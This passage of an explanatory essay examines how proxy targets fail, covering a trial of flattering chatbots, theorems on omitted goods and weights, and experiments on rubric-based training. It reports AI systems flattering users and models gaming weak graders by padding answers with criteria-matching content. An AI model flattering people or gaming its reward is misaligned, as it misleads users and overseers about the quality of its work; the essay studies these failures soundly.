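In its first account, OpenAI blamed the update's focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people grew tired of flattery, which a randomized trial has since tested.

### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions and processing. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person had done or was considering something unwise, so that agreement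 might do harm.

Participants who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles in conversations of three turns each, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

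Satisfaction with real social life, however, was lower in the flattered group, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The time people spent with others did not differ significantly between the groups, and the flattered group did not feel significantly less understood by other people. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the flattery raised the standard by which participants judged their friends and families.

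The effect is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though a preregistered one. The trial also found no difference between the chatbots in emotional well-being. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the main comparison was between two chatbots, so it provides less evidence about whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

Flattery may harm friendships more directly by making people surer that they are in the right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, each with about 800 people, in which flattered participants judged their own behavior in a conflict more favorably and were less willing to repair the relationship. When people discussed their own conflicts in live conversations instead of considering hypothetical ones, the first effect was about half as large and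 the second about a third as large. However, in an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

### Do objective measures escape the problem?

User approval is an attitude, and on an objective list theory people can approve of a conversation that does them no good. Measuring facts about people's lives instead prevents a system from scoring well just by pleasing the person who gives the rating, but the measure can still change for other reasons while the good does not. The heart traces, health spending and stroke records were all facts of this kind, and they still misled the people who used them.

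Objective measures can also miss a loss that people feel. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a system that measured friendship by hours spent with other people would have detected no significant change, even though the participants' own reports showed one. If a second model grades the chatbot's answers against a rubric, the grader's verdict becomes the new stand-in, and a weak grader may get it wrong.

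Ruan and colleagues propose combining surveys with behavioral and administrative data across six areas of life, including physical, relational and financial well-being. They stress that nobody has yet tested the scheme in a field trial and that it isn't a ready-made reward function. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend using several measures, along with people's own accounts of their experience. This approach would have given more weight to the doubts of OpenAI's testers.

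Using several measures helps when they fail for different reasons. With the flattering chatbots, approval rose, hours stayed level and social satisfaction fell. A developer who saw all three would have had a reason to investigate. But several measures can all miss the same harm. In the arrhythmia trial, the extra heartbeats and a series of nonfatal symptoms, even taken together, gave doctors no sign that the drugs were killing people.

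### What a trial on the final good can catch

The arrhythmia trial revealed the danger because the investigators counted deaths. They did not need to know how the drugs killed, or even suspect that they did. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike in almost everything but the treatment, so a large difference in deaths must come from the treatment, by whatever route. Unlike an audit of the stand-in, such a trial can therefore reveal a failure that nobody has imagined.

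A trial can still miss small harms. If the drugs had raised the death rate by a tenth, from 3.0 to 3.3 percent, a trial would have needed more than 50,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could do a lot of harm through effects of that size. Slow harms are also hard to detect, and three weeks may be too short to see damage to a friendship.

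Death is also unusually easy to count. A trial of friendship has to use another stand-in, such as satisfaction on a seven-point scale. If satisfaction fell, people's friendships might have got worse, or people might only have started to expect more of them. Some effects also spread beyond the people in the trial. If flattery from chatbots changed what everyone expected of their friends, the group without a chatbot would change too, and the difference between the groups would understate the harm.

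Doctors can also read too much into a trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied arrhythmia results from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that the drug harmed those patients.

A drug stays the same after its trial, but an AI system changes if its developers keep retraining it. A system that searches for new ways to raise its measure may also find actions that no trial included. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year before it withdrew the flattering one. The version that Ibrahim and colleagues tested in early 2026 was already more than a year old.

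## What happens when the list omits a good or weighs the goods wrongly?

A target can fail even if every measure in it is accurate, because it may leave out something that matters or give the goods it includes the wrong relative importance. Schools have made both errors, and designers of AI systems could too. They would make the first by telling a system to promote health and knowledge but forgetting friendship, and the second by including friendship at a tenth of its true importance.

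### What Chicago's tests left out

Some Chicago teachers responded to the high-stakes tests of 1996 by altering answer sheets, but teachers could also raise scores without breaking any rules. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the city put 71 elementary schools on probation in 1996–97, and by 1997 staff in those schools were extremely worried about their jobs. Scores on the Iowa test rose substantially over the rest of the decade, though changes in the city's pupil population may account for part of the rise.

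Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that the gains came largely from test-specific skills and from pupils trying harder. The same pupils made no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, where the stakes were low, placed more pupils in special education, and pre-emptively held some back a year.

A pass mark can distort teaching even within a tested subject. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied rules such as the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a federal law that judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a set level of proficiency. Under such rules, a school gains from lifting a pupil just over the pass mark, but gains little from teaching one who is already well above it or has no real chance of reaching it soon. After Chicago introduced such rules, fifth-grade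 scores rose in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils did no better.

Suppose a school's target is to get as many pupils as possible to the pass mark of 50. Three pupils are at 20, 46 and 80, and the school has ten hours of tutoring, each of which raises one pupil's score by a point. To get the most passes, the school should give four hours to the second pupil. The other six hours can't produce another pass, so the target gives the school no reason to spend them on the first pupil. The target includes all three pupils, but it gives no weight to most of what they could learn.

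A computer that drew up timetables to produce the best official results would have made the same choices, so they don't require a private interest such as keeping a job. A teacher who cared only about the results would have cut science for as long as the time saved raised a score. A teacher who cared only about her pupils' education would have kept more science lessons if she saw what the pupils were missing, but she might have cut them in good faith if she trusted the district's judgment that reading and mathematics mattered most. The special education placements are closer to gaming, because they can change which pupils count toward a school's results.

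### Why an omitted good falls as far as it can

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of what happened to science lessons. In its model, the world contains several goods, each with a lowest possible level. More of any good is always better but uses more of a shared resource. A designer gives a system a target that covers only some of the goods, and the system changes the world to raise that target as far as the resource allows. If the system settles at a point where the target can go no higher, every omitted good is at its lowest possible level.

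To prove this, suppose the system has finished optimizing and friendship, which the designer left out, is still above its lowest level. Reducing friendship slightly would free some of the resource without changing the target, because friendship isn't part of it. Spending that resource on health, which is in the target, would then raise the target, so the system had not finished. The same reasoning applies to any omitted good above its lowest level.

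The proof does not depend on the system's motives or on any measurement error. It assumes that cutting an omitted good always frees something that the listed goods can use, which is false when goods support each other. For example, a system that pursued Fletcher's list, which omits health, would still have a reason to keep people fairly healthy, because health serves the listed goods. Once better health no longer served those goods, the proof would apply again.

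Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and users' attention and screen space are limited:

*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only the first two goods. Suppose that no good can fall below zero and that the website starts with levels of 3, 3, 5 and 5, which use 68 of the 100 units.

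| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses the 32 spare units, and total value rises to its maximum of 20. After that it can raise the target only by taking from diversity and well-being. The damage starts small and is worst at the end. Raising the target by its last 1 percent, from 14 to 14.14, eliminates what remains of diversity and well-being and lowers total value by almost 2.

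The table assumes that the system uses all the spare resources before it cuts anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about the order, so the omitted goods could start to fall immediately.

### When the result is worse than before

Losing the omitted goods does not always leave people worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two equally important goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

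2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20

The best possible outcome has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A system that pursues only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. If people started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so the system leaves them slightly better off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem seems to imply a worse outcome. They show that total value will end up below any chosen level if an omitted good can fall far enough and a condition that Neth calls Compactness holds. Compactness means that, given the available resources, no good can rise or fall forever while total value stays above a fixed level. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the system would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and total value would be about −5.7.

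Neth objects that the theorem predicts harm only if the lowest possible level is low enough, and it may not be. He also objects that Compactness excludes any scale of value with a bottom. If we pass *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, every outcome keeps its rank, and a system that pursues only happiness makes the same mistake as before. But Compactness no longer holds, so it cannot explain the mistake.

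He proposes two other conditions. **Minimal Balance** holds if every best achievable outcome has at least one omitted good above its lowest level. The system then cannot reach a best outcome, because it drives all the omitted goods to their lowest levels. **Actual Balance**, which is stronger, holds if some omitted good is above its lowest level today and every achievable outcome that puts this good at its lowest level is worse than today's. The system then eventually makes things worse than they are today. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever people start, but Actual Balance holds if they start with 3 of each and fails if they start with 2 of each.

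Actual Balance suits a list of welfare goods because people can apply it without knowing the weights. They only have to judge which outcomes are worse than the present. Suppose a system pursues health and knowledge but omits friendship. Most people would probably say that no achievable gain in health and knowledge would make up for having as little friendship as people can have. If they are right, a system that finished optimizing would leave people worse off than today, as long as friendship competes with the other two goods for time or money.

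Neth also distinguishes two ways to measure the loss. Compared with the best possible outcome, pursuing happiness alone loses about 2.4. Compared with the present, it loses 1.75 from the better start and gains 0.25 from the worse one. The first figure is the value of a fuller target, so if measuring beauty would lose people more than that, they would do better to keep the crude target. Neth stresses that all these results describe where optimization ends, not how soon it gets there.

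### A complete list with the wrong weights

Adding every missing good would prevent this failure, but the system could still trade the goods off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a system that values all the goods people value and always prefers more of each, but makes different trade-offs between them. Such a system moves toward the frontier, the set of outcomes in which one good can rise only if another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that it could end up anywhere on the frontier, because for every point there is some set of trade-offs under which the system ranks that point highest. Bad trade-offs can therefore make people worse off by at most the difference between the best and worst points on the frontier.

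One example is a restaurant-management system whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate data on both, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

The loss from a given error depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true value of two goods is 2*a* + *b* and the system maximizes *a* + 2*b*. If the frontier is a quarter circle, *a*² + *b*² = 1, the best outcome is *a* = 0.89 and *b* = 0.45, worth 2.24. The system swaps the two amounts and gets 1.79, a loss of 20 percent. If the frontier is a straight line, *a* + *b* = 1, the best outcome is all *a*, worth 2. The system chooses all *b*, worth 1, a loss of 50 percent. If people can have up to one unit of each good without any trade-off, the system chooses one of each, which is also the best outcome, so the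 wrong weights cause no loss.

On a curved frontier, even a badly underweighted good does better than one the designer left out. The next table shows what a system would choose for the website, whose four goods are in fact equally important, if it added them up with various weights.

| Weights in the target | Levels of the four goods | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |
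| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

The loss is only 5 percent when the weights are wrong by a factor of two, but 29 percent when two goods are left out. Someone who is unsure how much friendship matters is therefore much safer giving it a rough weight than omitting it. But if that weight is only a tenth of what it should be, most of the benefit of including friendship is lost.

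A complete list usually rules out the very worst outcome, because that outcome tends to be low in every good and so is not on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that a system can rank the worst achievable outcome highest only if no other achievable outcome has more of every good or less of every good. They consider this possible but not very natural.

They also set aside separate goods and consider systems whose values agree with ours about nearly every outcome. In one example, a railroad junction has two trains, and people rate the four settings of its switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes the trains crash, 0. A system that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will cause the crash. One such error is enough, however many outcomes there are, unless people regard some outcomes as perfect. In that case, the system must also misjudge every perfect outcome.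 Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, no standard short of complete agreement can rule out a disastrous system, because its error can be confined to an arbitrarily narrow region around the worst outcome.

These proofs show that bad value functions exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the functions they construct are not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce.

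### Models trained on rubrics

Developers already train language models on weighted lists of criteria. When a medical question has no single right answer, they can write a rubric with criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms", and a second model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The simplest rule for combining welfare goods is also a weighted sum. The criteria describe answers rather than lives, but experiments with these rubrics show what a single trained system does with a stated list.

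In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers on the same rubrics, but they did not use its grades in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The stronger grader agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

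This design separates two kinds of failure. If the grader credits criteria that the panel rejects, the score no longer reflects the rubric. The rubric itself no longer reflects quality if the panel agrees that an answer satisfies it but still considers the answer worse.

With the weak grader, the reward diverged from the rubric. It rose sharply throughout training, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39 percent of these criteria at first and 65 percent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. Models two and four times as large showed the same increase in medicine. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward.

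The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often: giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting points that the answer merely implied, and accepting something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion asked for. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same.

Results on an outside test, HealthBench, support the panel's verdicts. On this set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.28, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.32 and stayed there. But some of the strong grader's apparent mistakes may be the panel's. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared both with human experts, the strong grader matched the experts' verdicts about as well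 as the panel's members did.

The second failure occurred even with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's medical answers with the trained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. For 432 of the 500 questions, each comparison produced a majority preference. Of these, the majority preferred the trained model's answer on 373 (86 percent) when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 355 (82 percent) without it.

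| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria for including things that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the others fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. When a rubric rewarded a safety disclaimer, the model supplied it about 26 percent of the time at first and about 60 percent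 later. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. As the model met more of the criteria for including information, it tended to make more errors, but the proportion of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many it met. The extra errors therefore seem to have come mostly from saying more. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it might mislead, and the same is likely true for someone listing welfare goods.

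The comparison without a rubric was not fully neutral. The judges were told to rate conciseness, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a short, accurate one. The trained model tended to write long lists with several errors, so it might have lost by less under different instructions. Each setting also had only one training run, and nobody retrained the model with different weights to see whether the problem went away. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original questions.

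Even so, the ratings fit the theorem about omitted goods. Conciseness, which had almost no weight and conflicted directly with completeness, fell furthest. Safety, which the rubrics rewarded through disclaimers, barely changed. Conciseness did not reach the bottom of the scale, but training was limited and answers could not exceed 2,000 tokens.

The model had no salary or career, so the usual kind of conflict of interest cannot explain these results. An assistant that cared only about informing patients would not have written these answers if it could tell they were padded. They are what an assistant that cared only about the rubric would write, but a conscientious junior doctor might also write them if her supervisor had told her that the checklist defined a good answer.

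### Can a different scoring rule protect the goods?

The most direct remedy is to add what is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria about errors and adding penalties for specific faults. This works for faults that someone has noticed, and each new penalty needs its own weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the target as the world changes. At each stage, the target would cover the two goods that add the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the system would hold everything else constant. When the website has levels of 7, 7, 1 and 1, for example, a little more of the resource does seven times as much good for diversity as for revenue, so shifting some from revenue to diversity would raise total value. They prove that repeating this process leads to the best outcome if Compactness holds. Neth replies that the process requires people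 to measure every good and know how much each one matters at every stage, and that people who could do this would have had little need for a simplified target.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, test a less demanding method. At each training step they remove a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria from the reward, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the models' answers to questions from other sources. For their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, dropout slowed the decline in science scores but did not stop it. The stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell by 21.5 points without dropout, by 18.0 with about 30 percent dropout and by 16.4 with about 50 percent. The benefit in medicine was smaller, 1 to 2 points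 on average late in training, and removing 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none.

Dropout makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit, but Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over many steps, it doesn't change the relative merits of different answers under that rubric. A good that is missing from the full list is also missing from every random part of it that dropout uses. Their stronger judge also applied a rubric, so the experiment could not detect harm to qualities that the test rubrics left out. They also tried a method that shifts weight toward whichever criteria best distinguish the model's current answers. It did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it concentrated pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

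Another approach is to change how the scores combine. A weighted sum lets a large gain in one good offset the collapse of another. A non-compensatory rule, such as multiplying the scores or setting a floor for each good, limits this. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed its Human Development Index from the ordinary average of a country's scores for health, education and income to their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 under the old rule and 0.62 under the new one, while a country with 0.7 for all three gets 0.70 under both.

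Multiplication also makes mistaken weights less harmful. If the website's system overweights the first two goods tenfold but maximizes a weighted geometric mean instead of a weighted sum, it chooses levels of about 6.7, 6.7, 2.1 and 2.1, and total value is 17.7 rather than the 15.5 that the sum produces. But if the designers leave out diversity and well-being, multiplication doesn't protect them, and total value is 14.1 as before.

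This protection has a drawback if one good really can make up for another. On the earlier straight frontier, *a* + *b* = 1, with a true value of 2*a* + *b*, maximizing the sum with the weights reversed loses 50 percent of the achievable value, and maximizing the geometric mean loses 33 percent. But with the correct weights, maximizing the geometric mean still produces some of each good and loses 17 percent, while maximizing the sum loses nothing.

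A geometric mean also makes strong assumptions about priorities, because it gives the most weight to whichever good scores lowest. If a country scores 0.6 for health and 0.2 for income, a small gain in income raises the index three times as much as an equal gain in health. Someone who thinks longer lives matter most in poor countries could reasonably object.

Ruan and colleagues rely mainly on floors, which are agreed minimum levels for each important area of life. They would normally allow an organization to expand an AI system only if it raised overall flourishing without pushing any of these areas below its floor or causing unacceptable losses to any affected group. They imagine a company whose AI system raises output by 15 percent and cuts errors by 12 percent, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. Their rules would require the company to redesign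 the work, even though the system might count as a success in a normal business review. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights. The system that pursues *a* + 2*b* on a straight frontier would fail that test, because its chosen outcome is worth only half as much as the best one when the weights are reversed.

Yet Ruan and colleagues suggest an ordinary weighted sum of profit and flourishing as an AI system's own objective, and their flourishing score is itself a weighted sum. The safeguards apply when people review the system. Between reviews, a system that maximized the sum could still trade friendship for income.

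Building the floors into the objective would help. If the website's system pursued only revenue and engagement but had to keep diversity and well-being at 4 or above, it would choose about 5.8, 5.8, 4 and 4, for a total of 19.7. That is nearly the best possible total, even though two of the goods have no weight. But designers can set floors only for goods they know about and can measure. The system would also hold both goods at exactly 4, because raising them further wouldn't improve its score. Chicago's pass mark had the same effect on pupils who were already above it.

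Where the designers set the floors matters too. Floors of 6 for each of the website's four goods would require 144 units of a resource when only 100 are available, so no outcome would be acceptable. A rigid floor can also block improvements. If people's friendships were at 2 and the floor was 4, a program that raised them to 3 would still fail.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to make human flourishing a technical goal, but they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. They would let individuals and communities decide what a system should pursue on their behalf. A user could then add a good that the designers had forgotten or correct a weight that did not suit her. This would work best for losses she could notice, such as fewer evenings with friends, and less well for losses that were gradual, hard to see or borne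 by someone else.

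## What happens when a measure is pushed far beyond its usual range?

Even a complete list with sensible weights rests on evidence from ordinary life. Researchers can find out what an extra hour of company does for people who get five hours a week, but they have little evidence about people who get 60, because hardly anyone does. If a system pushes a measure that far, the relationship that justified using it may no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this extremal divergence can arise.

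### Too simple a model, or a new regime

In the case they call model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but people have described it too simply. Suppose that *h* hours of company a week benefit a person by

*G* = 2*h* − 0.05*h*²

The benefit peaks at 20 hours and turns negative above 40. A researcher who surveys people with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours of company, and fits a straight line to the results, gets

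predicted benefit = 0.67 + 1.5*h*

The line explains 99 percent of the variation, so the survey gives her no reason to doubt it.

| Hours a week | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 15 |
| 20 | 30.7 | 20 |
| 40 | 60.7 | 0 |
| 60 | 90.7 | −60 |

A system that relies on this line and can arrange up to 60 hours of company will choose 60, the worst option in the table. This happens even though the survey contained no noise and the hours were accurate.

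In a change of regime, the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for is different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Similarly, time with other people might steadily benefit someone until it cuts into their sleep, and harm them after that.

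Better analysis of ordinary cases can solve the first problem. If the researcher had fitted a curve to the same six points, she would have found the peak at 20 hours, although with noisy data she could easily have missed it. But data from below a threshold cannot reveal a change in behavior above it. Someone has to test the higher range or understand the mechanism well enough to predict the change.

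An official who cared only about people's welfare and trusted the line would choose 60 hours, as would one who cared only about the predicted benefit.

### Blood sugar

Doctors judge long-term blood sugar by HbA1c, the percentage of a person's hemoglobin that has sugar attached. People with diabetes who have lower levels have fewer heart attacks, so lowering the level to normal seemed reasonable. The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, tested this on 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their median level at the start was 8.1 percent. Doctors aimed for less than 6 percent in one group and 7.0 to 7.9 percent in the other.

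| Outcome | Intensive treatment (5,128 people) | Standard treatment (5,123 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c reached | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 |
| Low blood sugar needing medical help | 538 | 179 |

The investigators ended the intensive treatment early, after an average of three and a half years, because it had caused about one extra death for every 95 people. This happened even though nobody had gamed the measure, the doctors wanted their patients to live, and the blood tests were accurate.

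The cause of the excess deaths in ACCORD is still uncertain, but later evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that doctors lowered blood sugar past its best level. A 2010 reanalysis by Riddle and colleagues found the excess deaths among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c had stayed above 7 percent. Patients who got close to the target did not die more often. ADVANCE, another large trial published in 2008, brought average levels down to 6.5 percent more gradually and found no increase in deaths. The harm may therefore have come from how aggressively doctors treated patients whose levels would not fall, perhaps through the drugs they used. That would make ACCORD partly a case like the arrhythmia drugs, which did harm separately from their effect on the measure.

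### Chickens, cows and spruce trees

Farm animals are a clearer case, because breeders have pushed yield further than doctors can push blood sugar. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Rauw and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, drew on more than 100 publications about chickens, pigs and dairy cattle, and described metabolic, reproductive and health problems that accompanied high yields. They suggested that an animal has limited resources, so if breeding commits most of them to growth or milk, few are left for coping with disease or stress.

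This account combines an omitted good with extremal divergence. The breeders' target omitted fertility, but a modest rise in yield might do little harm because the animals had reserves to draw on. The harm grew as those reserves ran out. The animals did not know what the breeders were measuring, so they could not have gamed it.

Breeders repaired some of the damage by changing the target, which was possible because they could measure the traits they had left out. The main US index for dairy cattle added length of productive life and udder health in 1994, and fertility in 2003. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that once breeders could also select on DNA, the genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health of Holstein cows went from nearly flat to clearly favorable.

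The best-known case from government is German forestry, which James Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony managed woodland for a steady yield of timber. They replaced mixed woods with rows of trees of the same age, mostly Norway spruce. The first generation grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old woods had built up. The second often did much worse, and a German forester whom Scott quotes estimated the loss in production at 20 to 30 percent. The foresters who chose the policy never saw this decline, because a generation of trees takes most of a century to grow.

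Scott calls the story a parable, and the actual history is more complicated. Villagers had grazed animals and raked leaf litter in many of the old woods for centuries, so the spruce did not always replace rich, undisturbed forest. Foresters were also arguing about single-species planting long before Scott, and by the 1880s Karl Gayer in Munich was campaigning for mixed forests. Scott links the decline to *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but that word became common in the 1980s to describe damage that scientists blamed mainly on air pollution. The villagers lost firewood and grazing immediately, because the state disregarded their needs and not because it pushed a measure to an extreme. The story shows how slowly this kind of failure can appear, but it is poor evidence of how large the damage was.

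### Goods with a best level

Many aspects of health have a best level. People can sleep, eat or weigh too much as well as too little. Some items on philosophers' lists of welfare goods may also have a best level. Aristotle thought that each virtue lies between an excess and a deficiency, and too much self-respect may amount to arrogance. Knowledge is different, since it is hard to name a point at which knowing more is bad for someone in itself, although she may lose friendships because of the time she spends learning.

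A measure can also have a point past which more is worse, even if the good it tracks has none. Perhaps no friendship can be too deep, but people can have too many hours of company. A weighted sum that gives hours of company a positive weight ignores this limit. It counts the sixtieth hour as much as the sixth, so adding hours always raises the system's score.

The designers could instead reward closeness to a best level *h*\*, with a term such as

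−(*h* − *h*\*)²

They would not need to know the best level exactly. In the example, aiming for 25 hours when the best level is 20 loses only 1.25 of the 20 units of benefit, whereas asking for more hours without limit ends with a benefit of −60. But the best level differs between people, and someone who prefers five hours could be miserable with 20.

This remedy assumes that a system given a best level will keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this on two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, then saw the new state and its reward. Both models could usually keep one fluctuating quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well but then pushed one far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by five units each step. It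 finished 10,978 units above the target for one quantity and 3 above for the other.

Another task involved two goals with diminishing returns and a limit of ten units per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was giving all ten to the first goal, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to keep the goals balanced helped considerably, but even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

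The two-part test suggests that these failures are closer to incompetence than to Goodhart's law, even though the models seemed to be maximizing one thing. The reward fell as a quantity moved away from its target, so a system trying to maintain balance, or just to maximize the reward, would have stopped. Private interests are also an unlikely explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several others, including that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions or fell back on a habit of maximizing when confused. They ran ten trials per task with each model and published examples of failures rather than rates, and today's models are far more capable. Still, the experiment shows that a correct target does not guarantee correct behavior over a long task.

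### The rise and fall of the true score

In most AI training, the target has no best level, and training pushes the reward higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the reward rises. Because human judgments are expensive, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices, then optimized a language model against each one while tracking the gold model's score.

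The gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, so that it measures how far the language model has moved from its original version. The gold score followed

best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *α* captures the early gain and *β* the later loss. Reinforcement learning here means training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

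With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak comes at *d* = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers, the gain doesn't disappear until about 24 million answers. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when nothing restrains it. If the formula holds that far, a developer who trained for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would lose the whole gain.

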